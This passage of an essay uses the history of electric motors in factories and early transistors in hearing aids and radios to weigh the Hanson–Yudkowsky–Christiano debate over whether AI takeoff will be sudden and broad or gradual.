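# How the transistor, the laser and other enabling inventions spread across fields, and what this suggests about AI

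## What counts as a simultaneous jump, and why it matters for AI takeoff

An enabling technology is an invention that people in many unrelated fields use as a component or a method, such as the electric motor, the transistor or the laser. Economists have studied such inventions since the early 1990s, under the name *general-purpose technologies*, mostly to explain why economies grow over the very long run. More recently, people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have turned to the same history to judge how abruptly AI will change the world, because past inventions are the nearest thing they have to data.

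*Takeoff* is the passage from AI of limited effect to AI that transforms the economy or broadly exceeds human abilities. Arguments about takeoff are usually about speed, but much of the disagreement is about breadth. Some people expect AI to spread as earlier inventions did, into one field after another over decades, while others expect a single system to improve at many things at once. If abilities arrive one field at a time, people can learn from problems with the early ones and prepare for the rest. They would have little warning if one advance improved dozens of abilities together, because dangerous ones, such as writing malicious software or designing the next AI, would arrive along with the harmless ones.

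### The dispute

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who thinks that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone, debated this on a blog in 2008. Hanson argues that innovation usually comes in many small steps, with an occasional bigger one. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, he adds that academic progress is not "lumpy" in any field, judging by how often people cite each paper. He accepts that progress was unusually rapid in the industrial revolution and the computer age, but wrote in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) that even then single breakthroughs rarely changed everything at once.

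Hanson finds "foom" implausible. In this scenario, an AI discovers a far faster way to improve itself, and the method works across a very wide range of tasks. In a passage quoted in the forum post *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he puts the chance of the whole scenario at much less than one percent, partly because technologies that broadly improve abilities are "quite rare", as are very sudden advances and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. He allows exceptions for the human, farming and industrial revolutions, each of which was, in a sense, probably the result of one underlying innovation. But he regards these as the three biggest in history, and in each of them large parts of the world grew together.

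Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over the gradualist side with a 2018 post called *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone can build a very powerful AI, someone will be able to build a somewhat worse one with nearly as large an effect, so the economy should speed up visibly beforehand. As a test, he predicted that there will be a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, and doubling in four would require growth of roughly 19 percent a year. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Scott Alexander's account of the debate in Astral Codex Ten, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

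In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange, Yudkowsky's reply relies heavily on a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. He argues that human brains have nearly the same design as chimpanzee brains, plus a small addition. Natural selection favoured the human version for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the same brains later built nuclear plants. He concludes that "There are in fact ways to eat whole swaths of domains at once." He also argues that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the impact. As an example, he asks which cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year earlier.

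Christiano answers that evolution never tried to make chimpanzees good at science or technology, so a small change could unlock a lot of unused potential. Companies do try to make AI useful, so if a simple change made a system ten times better, some company would already have made it. Yudkowsky concedes that this should alter the curve, but says Christiano doesn't explain what the new curve would look like. Both points seem right. The chimpanzee case shows that a small design change can open many domains together, but it is weak evidence of how often engineers, who work toward usefulness from the start, will stumble on such a change. Alexander concluded that the case deserves limited weight.

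Some of the other evidence is about how sudden a gain was and has little to do with how many fields it reached. In Overcoming Bias' *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, Hanson says Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero to him, a program that discarded all the human knowledge of Go that earlier versions had used and played better without it. That was a fast gain in one game, and a jump in a single field, however big, is compatible with the view that inventions reach fields one by one. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI, is more relevant because Yudkowsky saw in it many abilities that seemed to "click" at the same moment.

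People also disagree about whether one AI will do many jobs. Eric Drexler, an engineer, expects a large number of narrow services, often from separate firms. Hanson is sympathetic. In his Overcoming Bias post *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he compares fears of one all-purpose AI to Marx's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher whom Hanson quotes, objects that in machine learning a system trained as a whole tends to beat one assembled from parts. Another critic in the post adds that if many services need similar faculties, merging them would probably be more efficient. On the critics' view, the economics of building AI make it broad, regardless of what happened with motors.

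Writers use "slow takeoff" to mean different things. On the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale, as given by AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, but Christiano's "slow" takeoff could fit inside a few years. The LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues for "smooth" and "sharp" instead, which are better terms because smooth progress can still be very quick. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson modelled takeoff from trends in computing and predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs (weighted by economic value) and AI that can do all of them, with no break in the trend. The smoothness of progress is also separate from its breadth, since many fields could improve smoothly at the same time,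 or a single field could improve abruptly.

Much of this debate took place in the rationalist community, an online circle that calls trading analogies back and forth "reference class tennis". Christiano cites ships, computers and chess programs, Yudkowsky cites the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers, and either can go on indefinitely. It is fairer to settle the definitions first and then ask the same questions of every historical case, including the awkward ones.

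### General-purpose technologies

A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors use, that keeps improving long after its invention, and that pays off only as its users invent further things around it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in a 1995 paper. *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure* (Cave, Waterson and Battisti, 2023) credits them with the requirements of use across many sectors and further invention by users ("innovation complementarity"), and traces the requirement of continued improvement to Richard Lipsey and colleagues in 1998.

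Innovation complementarity matters most for timing. A general-purpose technology creates opportunities, but each field has to do its own redesigning to use them, so a hospital and a telephone company need not finish at the same time.

Scholars disagree about which technologies count as general-purpose. Some count two or three since the industrial revolution, while others count a handful in every period. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey report the economic historian Alexander Field's objections to the concept. The cotton gin did one job but arguably had large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen is "general-purpose" and hardly matters. Bekar and colleagues defend the concept with a list of six characteristics, and exclude the pen because it has many close substitutes.

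That defence is weaker than it looks. Cave and colleagues note that gas and electricity competed intensely for the household market in the 1930s, so a rule against substitutes could exclude electricity as well as the pen. A better reason to exclude the pen is that few industries have had to reorganise around it. Bekar and colleagues are more convincing when they say that the difference between general-purpose and other technologies is "a matter of degree". Their example is the electronic computer, which clearly was not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, with no single moment of change between.

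Their review usefully defines these technologies by technical characteristics and leaves productivity surges out of the definition, so whether such inventions produce surges remains an open question. It also notes that many candidates never become widespread. Hydrogen fuel cells, for example, had much of the potential but had not become efficient enough to spread by the time of the review. The motor, the transistor and the laser all did spread, so choosing them as examples means selecting successes. That selection favours inventions with wide effects, so it would not explain a finding that they moved through the economy slowly and unevenly.

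### Jumps and bends

A *performance metric* is a measurable quantity that a field tries to improve, such as the cost of a computation. A *jump*, or discontinuity, is a single advance far ahead of the metric's past trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measures the size of a jump by how many years early it arrived.

Suppose that a metric had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and that a new device now takes it to 800. The gain is 200 units, which is 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have actually passed, so the device is 95 years ahead of schedule:

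$$\frac{800-600}{2} - 5 = 95$$

The size of the jump depends mostly on the old rate. Had the metric been rising by 40 units a year, 800 would have been exactly on schedule and there would be no jump. The size also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. If the metric had been growing exponentially, at a third of one percent a year (the same 2 units on 600), the same calculation would give a jump of about 81 years.

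With real data, the shape of the trend can matter far more than that. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if the earlier ships are fitted with a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. It calls a jump "robust" if it clearly departs from a well-formed trend, which it acknowledges is a subjective judgment. Its researchers also searched where they suspected jumps, so the ten events they credit with robust jumps of over a century give only a loose upper bound on how common such events are.

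A *bend*, or growth-rate change, is a lasting change in the speed of progress, and it can happen without a jump. Land speed records rose by about 1.8 miles per hour each year just before jet-propelled cars appeared and by about 164 each year afterwards, yet no record was more than ten years ahead of one straight line through them all. A jump and a bend can also happen together. In 1987 the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 was 140 years ahead of the trend in maximum superconducting temperature, and the rate of progress went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. For takeoff, a bend may matter more than a one-time jump because its effect keeps growing.

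It is easy to pick the wrong metric. Nuclear weapons were a jump of roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in energy released per weight of explosive, but the same researchers found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. Yudkowsky complains that after a shock in AI, someone can always find a smooth trend underneath it. When Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models mostly stayed on trend in predicting a standard body of text, the essayist Gwern Branwen answered that a given score doesn't show when a model becomes useful. Christiano responded by offering predictions on any measure Yudkowsky chose, including dollars and jobs. He was right to ask for a measure, because an ability that matters should affect some quantity that people in the field already cared about, which is the one to plot.

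### Performance, adoption and economic effect

Even with the right metric, three different things could jump in many fields at once. *Performance* is what the best available device can do, *adoption* is how many people use the technology and how intensively, and *economic effect* is the resulting change in output, prices or wages. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI, like earlier general-purpose technologies, has its impact only after people turn better methods into applications and those applications spread.

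Yudkowsky accepts much of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He says scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait is bureaucratic. Flawless machine translation could arrive years before general AI without removing all the barriers to trade, because some are unrelated to language. He therefore expects world output to stay on trend almost until the end, even as the abilities of the best systems get far ahead of it. Christiano's doubling test, by contrast, measures economic effects.

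The slow rollout of electric motors in factories is evidence against a sudden economic transformation, but it barely affects Yudkowsky's main claim about performance. Motors would count against that claim if their *performance* had improved one field at a time. Likewise, a chatbot that gains users everywhere within months shows simultaneous adoption, but its performance gain in each field may be modest.

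A *simultaneous jump* that would support the sudden view is a set of jumps, caused by one invention, in the performance metrics of many unrelated fields within a short time. The length of that time is a matter of choice, but Christiano's four-year interval suggests a few years, and decades are plainly too long. Simultaneous bends would be weaker evidence of suddenness but still evidence of breadth.

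### Four questions for every case

For each invention, and each field that it reached, the questions are:

1. When did someone make the invention?
2. When did the field have its first product that used it?
3. When did the new technology first beat the old one on the measure that the field cares about?
4. Did the field's trend jump, bend, or do neither?

The answer to the third question is the *crossover date*. It can differ greatly between fields because the old technology is more entrenched in some than in others. If Hanson is right, crossover dates should be spread over decades, and most trends should continue or bend gently. If Yudkowsky is right, at least some inventions should show a cluster of crossovers and several jumps within a few years.

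The first question is hard to answer because a working prototype, a patent and a device that people would buy can be years apart, and the choice among them changes the length of every delay measured from that date. The answer to the second can also mislead, because a first product may be an expensive curiosity, and the field may rely on the old technology long after that product appears.

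## The electric motor in factories, 1880s to 1920s

The spread of electric motors through American factories became the standard example of a slow enabling technology largely because of Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford University. In the late 1980s, new electronics were spreading quickly, but measured productivity was growing disappointingly slowly. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. In a longer version, *The Modern Productivity Paradox in a Not-Too Distant Mirror*, David (1989) joked that people then could see dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". The account of what happened on the factory floor comes mostly from Warren Devine, an energy analyst who studied the engineering journals of the period.

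### Three ways to use a motor

In a typical factory of the 1870s, one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned iron or steel *line shafts*, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. Assembly's *Line Shafts and Belts* describes how a vertical main shaft carried the power up through early multistorey factories. The shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were working, and a broken engine could stop the whole plant.

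Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling current (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Two years later, Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable and efficient motors of more than one horsepower. At first, factory owners put a motor where the engine had been. In 1895, a visiting professor found one motor driving 1,200 looms through belts and shafts at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The mill got cheaper power from a dam upriver, but the power reached each loom the same way as before.

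With *group drive*, which spread from the 1890s, each department or set of related machines had its own motor and a fairly short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, probably the first to do this on a large scale, had 43 motors turning a total of about a mile of shafting. Managers could stop one department without stopping the rest, and factories typically saved 20 to 25 percent in coal. Group drive also allowed more freedom in designing buildings. The Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory had six wings at right angles to the main building, a plan that would have been very awkward to power with belts from a central shaft.

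*Unit drive* gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafting. Factories could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them and run cranes overhead where the belts had been. Workers could also carry portable tools to a heavy workpiece instead of moving it. At a meeting in 1901, Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 percent, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, and those satisfied with electric driving are probably overrepresented.

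These gains had little to do with the cost of power. Fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost, so even a large saving on power hardly mattered. Samuel Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed motors "even if they required several times the power" of shafts and belts. Manufacturers at first compared steam and electricity by cost per horsepower, which was the wrong measure.

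### The order in which uses arrived

Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, a longer report from 1982, gives the capacity of the equipment that drove American factory machinery, in thousands of horsepower:

| Year | All sources | Steam engines driving machines directly | Electric motors | Electric share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 5,848 | 4,581 | 16 | under 1% |
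| 1899 | 9,853 | 8,022 | 475 | 5% |
| 1909 | 18,563 | 12,026 | 4,582 | 25% |
| 1919 | 29,394 | 11,491 | 15,612 | 53% |
| 1929 | 43,158 | 6,857 | 33,844 | 78% |

Between 1899 and 1909, factories added roughly four million horsepower each of steam and electric motor capacity. Steam's share of factory power capacity fell below half only in the 1910s, some thirty years after the first factory motor. These figures overstate steam's decline, because many factories ran their motors on current from their own steam engines.

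Lighting came before motors. Edison had a practical lamp in 1879 and was selling electricity in 1882. His company encouraged customers to buy motors partly because motors would use electricity during the day, when few people needed lamps. Among manufacturers, early motors went mostly to trades that needed clean, steady power. Printers and publishers had over a quarter of all factory motor capacity in 1889, and clothing and textile makers were also early adopters.

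Electric light was available early, but households adopted it slowly. Only about 3 percent of American homes had it at the turn of the century, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article on David's work. Scientific American's *The Science and Art of Electricity, 1914* puts the share of homes with wiring at 10 percent in 1910 and 70 percent in 1930. Factories went from 25 to 78 percent electric drive over almost the same two decades. Although the first uses of electricity began at different times, most of the adoption in homes and factories happened at about the same time. A shared cause is likely, and the obvious candidate is cheap current from central power stations.

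### Why factories waited

The simplest reason factories were slow to electrify is that their old equipment still worked. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes much of the slow pace before the 1920s to owners who could not profitably scrap serviceable plants built for steam or water power. This is the problem of *capital turnover*, the rate at which owners replace buildings and machines. A firm building a new factory could plan it around motors, but a firm that added motors to the existing shafts of an old one missed most of the benefit. One Maine shoe factory used a motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

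The price of current also mattered, and electricity became cheaper than steam first in small plants, whose engines were less efficient. A steam engine of 5 to 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while one of 500 to 1,000 horsepower could run on 1.5 pounds. By 1891, a common charge for running a motor was $6 per horsepower per month, and the electrical engineer Louis Bell calculated that a small workshop could buy five horsepower for the daily wage of the man who tended its engine. Electricity was therefore cheaper for small users by 1891, but steam remained cheaper in most large plants into the early 1890s, unless they could bring in power from a distant river.

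Large users had no good alternative to generating their own electricity until the utilities grew. The steam turbine made big power stations much cheaper per unit of capacity, and state regulation let companies build regional networks without negotiating with each town. In 1909 factories generated the current for 64 percent of their motor capacity. In 1919 utilities supplied the current for 57 percent of it. According to David and Wright, electrification gained real momentum after 1914–17, when the utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms.

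The remaining obstacle was the need to redesign nearly everything around the motor. Engineers in the 1890s sensibly objected that unit drive needed much more motor capacity than group drive. If ten machines each needed 5 horsepower at their peak but rarely worked hard at the same time, one 10-horsepower motor might drive the group, while unit drive would require 50 horsepower of motors. In practice, unit drive often needed five to seven times the motor capacity, so it usually cost more to install. Savings on energy, labour and materials probably often made up for the extra cost, but they left unit drive with only a slight advantage over group drive. The large gains came from the redesign that unit drive made possible.

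To take full advantage of electric motors, factories needed new machines and new buildings. Toolmakers had designed their lathes for belts and pulleys, and by 1904 several of the largest had adapted only 30 percent of their models for unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. The cheap alternating-current motor, on sale from 1892, could not easily vary its speed, so it became widely useful only as factories turned to specialised machines that ran at nearly constant speeds. Factories could eventually move to single-storey buildings, with lighter walls that no longer had to support overhead shafting, and arrange their machines in a line. Manufacturers could not buy such a plant ready-made, and the gains from electric motors did not come automatically, so in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company was lending manufacturers motors and doing the engineering free of charge.

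Experts took decades to agree on which drive system was better. By 1904 most expected unit drive to win for nearly all large tools, yet in 1926 a General Electric engineer still found it difficult to choose between the systems without knowing all the conditions in a plant. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb) describes further invention by users as the main feature shared by general purpose technologies such as the electric motor. This further invention can make productivity look worse at first, a pattern some economists call the "productivity J-curve".

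### The broad rise of the 1920s

The history so far supports the view that enabling technologies spread slowly and unevenly, but David and Wright found a much less gradual pattern when they examined productivity in each industry.

Their measure is *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital. In American manufacturing it grew by less than one percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. The abstract of a later version, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, gives 6 percent. Productivity growth was faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. The exception was transportation equipment, where productivity had already grown exceptionally fast in the 1910s.

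The economist Arnold Harberger compares growth to yeast when a common cause raises the whole economy evenly, and to mushrooms when particular industries grow for unrelated reasons. He found the mushroom pattern in the United States of the 1970s and 1980s, while David and Wright found the yeast pattern in the 1920s. Factories also began to get more output from their capital. The ratio of capital to output rose in all 17 major industry groups between 1899 and 1909 but fell in 15 of them during the 1920s.

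One of their series makes it possible to size the change by AI Impacts' method of counting years ahead of trend. Productivity grew by 0.7 percent a year from 1889 to 1909 and by 5.3 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Ten years at the faster rate raise it by about 68 percent, which would have taken about 74 years at the slower one, so by 1929 manufacturing was about 64 years ahead:

$$\frac{10 \ln 1.053}{\ln 1.007} - 10 \approx 64$$

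That would be a moderate jump if a single advance had caused it, but the gain built up over a decade, so it is better to call it a bend. The faster growth partly lasted, though it fell back to about 2 percent a year in 1929–37, still nearly three times the old rate. The bend was in economic effect, so it does not show that motors suddenly improved at many jobs.

Output per unit of capital in manufacturing fell by about half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in the next ten years. An economist who looked only at this measure in 1919 would have had no reason to expect the rise, but one who counted electric motors might have.

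Slow adoption can end this way because firms may start using a technology well before they gain much from it. More than half of factory drive was electric in 1919, but unit drive probably did not become the usual form of electric drive until after the First World War. Nobody collected full statistics on the three systems, so Devine infers this from the engineering debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of the utilities. Total power capacity per unit of capital rose by more than a third between 1919 and 1929, which is consistent with this timing because unit drive needs much more motor capacity.

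The industries also needed some of the same things to benefit from motors. Suppose ten industries bought their first motors in different years between 1885 and 1905, but none could gain much until cheap current and machine tools designed for motors became available around 1917. Their productivity would then start to accelerate at about the same time. Investment conditions were also strong in the 1920s, so many firms could afford new plants at once.

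"Simultaneous" here means within the same decade, because the comparison is between whole decades. One industry could have sped up in 1920 and another in 1927. The evidence rules out a spread of thirty years between the industries' accelerations, but it can't show that they fell within the few years that a sudden takeoff would require.

### Whether the motors caused it

The main rival explanation for the surge is the change in the labour market. More than a million immigrants a year arrived in the United States in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to the general price level, were 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer. These changes affected every industry at about the same time, so they could also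 have produced growth across many industries at once, and we can't identify the cause from the breadth of the surge.

Industries with faster growth in output per worker tended to have faster growth in output per unit of capital. If firms had merely replaced expensive workers with machines, output per unit of capital should have fallen as output per worker rose. Output per unit of capital also rose more in industries that electrified more, and this correlation grew stronger over the decade. That is evidence that motors raised productivity, but an industry that built many new factories would have acquired motors, better layouts and assembly lines all at once, and a correlation across industries can't separate their effects.

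A rough calculation suggests that motors alone did not cause the productivity surge of the 1920s. Productivity rose by about 56 percent more than the old trend would have given. Even if every American factory had switched to unit drive in that decade and gained the 20 to 30 percent that Crocker's manufacturers reported, a large part of the surge would remain unexplained. The gains from switching may have been larger by the 1920s, with tools and buildings designed for motors, but many factories had still not switched by 1929.

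David and Wright treat motors as only part of the cause. In their account, electrification and a new high-wage labour market each made the other more valuable. For example, an electrified plant with a fast flow of materials was vulnerable to disruption, so a reliable long-term employee was worth more there. Management had also changed. The historian Alfred Chandler stressed the rise of large firms under salaried managers, and in the early 1920s Ford cut the time it took to turn ore in the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4.

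Britain offers a partial check. Wages jumped there too, and productivity growth in manufacturing rose from 0.6 percent a year before 1914 to 1.9 percent in 1924–37, with capital falling relative to output in every manufacturing group. But Britain built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933, and its manufacturing productivity grew faster after 1929 than in the five years before. Wages don't easily explain that timing, because they had risen by 1924. The arrival of cheap power explains it better. The British acceleration was much smaller than the American one, and David and Wright attribute the difference partly to schooling and to American firms' long experience with high wages. The most plausible reading is that cheap power did much to spread the acceleration across manufacturing industries in both countries, while labour and management account for a good deal of its size in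 the United States.

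## The transistor in hearing aids, radios and telephones

The transistor spread unevenly, even though it seemed easier to adopt than the electric motor. Manufacturers had to rebuild their factories before they gained much from the motor, whereas the transistor did the same job as the vacuum tubes already in electronic equipment. Hearing-aid makers used it in a product within five years of its invention, but electronic telephone exchanges, the use that had prompted the research, did not enter regular service until 1965.

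### What the transistor replaced

Tubes and transistors both amplify a weak electrical signal by using it to control a much larger current, which then carries a stronger copy of the signal. They can also act as switches, with the signal turning the current on or off. In a vacuum tube, the larger current is a stream of electrons that flows through a vacuum from a filament glowing like the one in a light bulb, and the weak signal goes to a metal grid in the stream's path. Because the filament has to be hot, tubes use a lot of power, give off heat, take time to warm up and eventually burn out. A transistor needs no filament, because it controls a current inside a solid piece of *semiconductor*, a material such as germanium or silicon that conducts electricity less well than a metal but better than glass.

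In *The Link Between Science and Invention*, the economist Richard Nelson (1962) noted that the transistor was much smaller than a vacuum tube, used much less energy and in many applications lasted longer. But it was more sensitive to temperature and still could not match tubes at high frequencies or high power. It was also more expensive at first, costing about five times as much as a comparable tube in the hearing aids of 1953.

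Few engineers were looking for a replacement for the vacuum tube. Ian Ross, in *The Foundation of the Silicon Age*, recalls that in 1947 tubes seemed able to meet every need anyone could think of. Ross later ran Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. The director of research there at the time, Mervin Kelly, was less satisfied with tubes. Telephone exchanges connected callers through slow electromechanical switches. Electronic switches would be far faster, but an exchange that used tubes would need huge banks of them, each liable to fail after a few months of constant use, according to Invention & Technology's *Sic Transit Transistor*. In 1945 Kelly set up a group to study semiconductors, with the long-term goal of replacing both the tube and the mechanical switch with a solid device.

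### Noisy, variable and expensive

On 16 December 1947, two members of the group, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, pressed two strips of gold foil onto a piece of germanium, a few hundredths of a millimetre apart, and got a more powerful signal out than they put in. Bell's first *point-contact transistor* used two fine wires instead of the foil. A small current through one wire made the germanium beneath the other conduct better, so a larger current could flow there. When Bell announced the device in June 1948, the New York Times reported it on page 46. The finished transistor was a metal cylinder slightly under an inch long, not much smaller than some miniature vacuum tubes manufacturers had made for the military.

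The early transistor also added noise to the signal and overloaded easily, and only about 20 percent of those that Bell made were usable. Nelson writes that its performance could change if someone slammed a door. Workers built each one by hand. Circuit designers had to rework the whole circuit when they replaced a tube with a transistor, because the two behaved differently.

William Shockley, who led the group's work on semiconductors, had a better design on paper by early 1948. His *junction transistor* has three layers of the same crystal, with different impurities in the middle layer than in the outer two. A small current into the middle layer lets a much larger one flow through all three. Bell grew a working example in 1950 and announced it in 1951. It was as quiet as the best tubes and used even less power than the point-contact type, but at first only one in twenty worked, so the price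 of each good transistor had to cover the cost of making twenty.

Much of the later progress was in manufacturing. In 1952 General Electric announced a method that melted dots of indium into both sides of a thin slice of germanium and then cut the slice into many transistors. Ross calls the result the first transistor that factories could readily make. Texas Instruments, then a small maker of instruments for the oil industry, produced a silicon transistor in 1954. Silicon junctions leak orders of magnitude less current than germanium junctions, which leak even at room temperature and perform badly when hot. Silicon transistors came later because silicon melts at 1,415 °C, compared with 937 °C for germanium, and reacts with the quartz crucibles that engineers used to grow germanium crystals.

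The most persistent problem was humidity, which ruined transistors even though engineers had praised them for having nothing to wear out. At first engineers sealed them in metal and glass, a technique borrowed from tubes. In the late 1950s, Jean Hoerni at Fairchild Semiconductor proposed the lasting solution, which was to leave a protective layer of oxide on the silicon. Ross says the industry took almost twenty years to solve the reliability problem completely.

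### Who paid for the improvement

AT&T licensed the transistor to other firms for $25,000, and more than two dozen bought a licence. The US Department of Justice had sued the company under antitrust law in 1949. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, argues that AT&T was therefore reluctant to start a new business selling transistors and may have wanted to avoid charging high prices for licences. At a meeting in September 1951, AT&T explained the technology to 301 people from industry, the military and universities, and the military paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. In 1952 AT&T held a second meeting to teach licensees how to make transistors, but much of that advice soon became useless because it was about the point-contact type.

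The armed forces wanted lighter, tougher radios and cared less about price. By 1952 the industry had made about 90,000 point-contact transistors and sold them mainly to the military, according to History of Computer Communications. By 1953 the military was funding half of Bell's transistor research and paying for pilot production lines at AT&T and four other companies. It also helped pay for a large transistor plant in Pennsylvania.

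These orders mattered because transistors became cheaper as companies made more of them. Mowery cites an estimate that each doubling of total output cut the production cost of early semiconductor devices by 20 to 30 percent. At those rates, a thousandfold increase in total output, or about ten doublings, would cut the cost to between 3 and 11 percent of its starting level. Sales rose from 1.3 million transistors in 1954 to about 850 million in 1966, according to Invention & Technology. All the civilian users benefited from the falling cost, but each needed a different price and level of quality before the transistor was worth buying.

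### Hearing aids

People with hearing loss were the first consumers to buy transistors, and they bought them to save on batteries. A typical vacuum-tube hearing aid had three tubes and two kinds of battery, an "A" battery to heat the filaments and an expensive high-voltage "B" battery to power the amplified signal. The batteries took up at least as much space as the rest of the device.

Hearing-aid makers had also been early customers for very small tubes and printed circuits, because wearers would pay for devices that nobody would notice (Mills, 2011, *Hearing Aids and the History of Electronics Miniaturization*). AT&T charged no royalties on transistors for hearing aids. Norman Krim, a manager at the electronics company Raytheon, started making point-contact transistors for this market in 1948, but customers returned most of them because a slight knock could break them. Once Raytheon could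 make junction transistors, Krim visited the largest hearing-aid companies and sold $3 million worth in two weeks.

The Sonotone 1010, a hearing aid with one transistor and two tubes, went on sale on 29 December 1952 for $229.50. Transistors were still noisy, so Sonotone used tubes in the first stages and the transistor only in the last, according to Hearing Aid Museum's *Sonotone 1010 Hybrid Hearing Aid*. Noise matters most in the early stages because every later stage amplifies it.

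The new aid was no smaller than earlier models, but it was cheaper to run. At the launch, TIME's *Transistorized Aid* reported Sonotone's claims that a B battery would last six months instead of three or four weeks, and an A battery twice as long as before. The A battery claim may be overstated. Removing one of the three filaments should cut the heating current by about a third, which would make the battery last only 50% longer, unless the missing tube had drawn more than a third of the current.

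In January 1953 the Maico company introduced a hearing aid that used only transistors and ran on a single small cell. Transistors made these aids more expensive to build, but wearers could recover the difference in about a year by spending less on batteries. Three-quarters of hearing aids contained transistors in 1953, and by 1954, 97 percent used only transistors. Annual sales rose by about half, to 335,000. Electric motors had taken decades to displace steam, but a hearing aid costs far less than a factory, and switching to a new one doesn't require rearranging a building.

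The early transistor hearing aids were unreliable. In Zenith's aids, moisture from the wearer's body made the transistors fail within weeks. But wearers kept buying, and the manufacturers learned from the failures. Texas Instruments entered the same market partly because customers there would pay $10 to $16 for a transistor.

Whether hearing aids improved suddenly depends on the measure. If Sonotone's figures are right, the life of the B battery jumped by a factor of six to nine, though we would need a record of battery life in the 1940s to say how many years of earlier progress that jump equals. Ernest Braun and Stuart Macdonald, in a history of semiconductors that Mills quotes, note that hearing aids shrank much more between 1938 and 1945 than in the next eight years, and conclude that the transistor merely let an old trend continue. But their comparison is a weak test, because those eight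 years end in 1953, when transistor aids had been on sale for only a year.

According to Hearing Loss Help, a portable tube aid weighed about seven pounds in 1924 and Zenith's one-piece tube aid weighed nine ounces in 1947, a fall of about 10 percent a year. Zenith's 1955 transistor aid, the Crusader, weighed 1½ ounces according to Distillations, which was about eight years ahead of that trend. Sonotone's 1956 model weighed 4¾ ounces with its battery, about three years behind the trend. A trend based on two models is crude, but the result broadly supports Braun and Macdonald on size.

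### Pocket radios

A hearing aid needs to amplify only sounds that people can hear, but a radio has to handle signals at much higher frequencies, and early germanium transistors did this poorly. This is one reason transistor radios came nearly two years after transistor hearing aids. Shockley studied the gap between the two products when he tried to forecast how fast transistors would spread.

The Regency TR-1 radio, which Texas Instruments developed with a small Indianapolis company, appeared in October 1954 for $49.95. Invention & Technology's *The Revolution In Your Pocket* describes how every component except the resistors needed some innovation. The loudspeaker was the smallest anyone had produced, apart from earphones, and the new low-voltage capacitors, which store electric charge, sometimes dried out and failed within six months. The electric motor also needed further invention, which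 slowed its spread, but the radio needed less, and two firms did most of it in under a year.

The Regency TR-1 transistor radio sold for considerably more than a portable tube radio, but its price still didn't cover the cost of its parts. It used four transistors, which cost $10 to $15 each at the time, and Texas Instruments charged $10 for all four. At full cost, the transistors alone would have cost about as much as the finished radio. Pat Haggerty, the vice president behind the project, was betting that high volume would bring the cost down. The partners made at least 100,000 radios in the first year or so, while Regency's marketing director had predicted sales of 20 million in three years.

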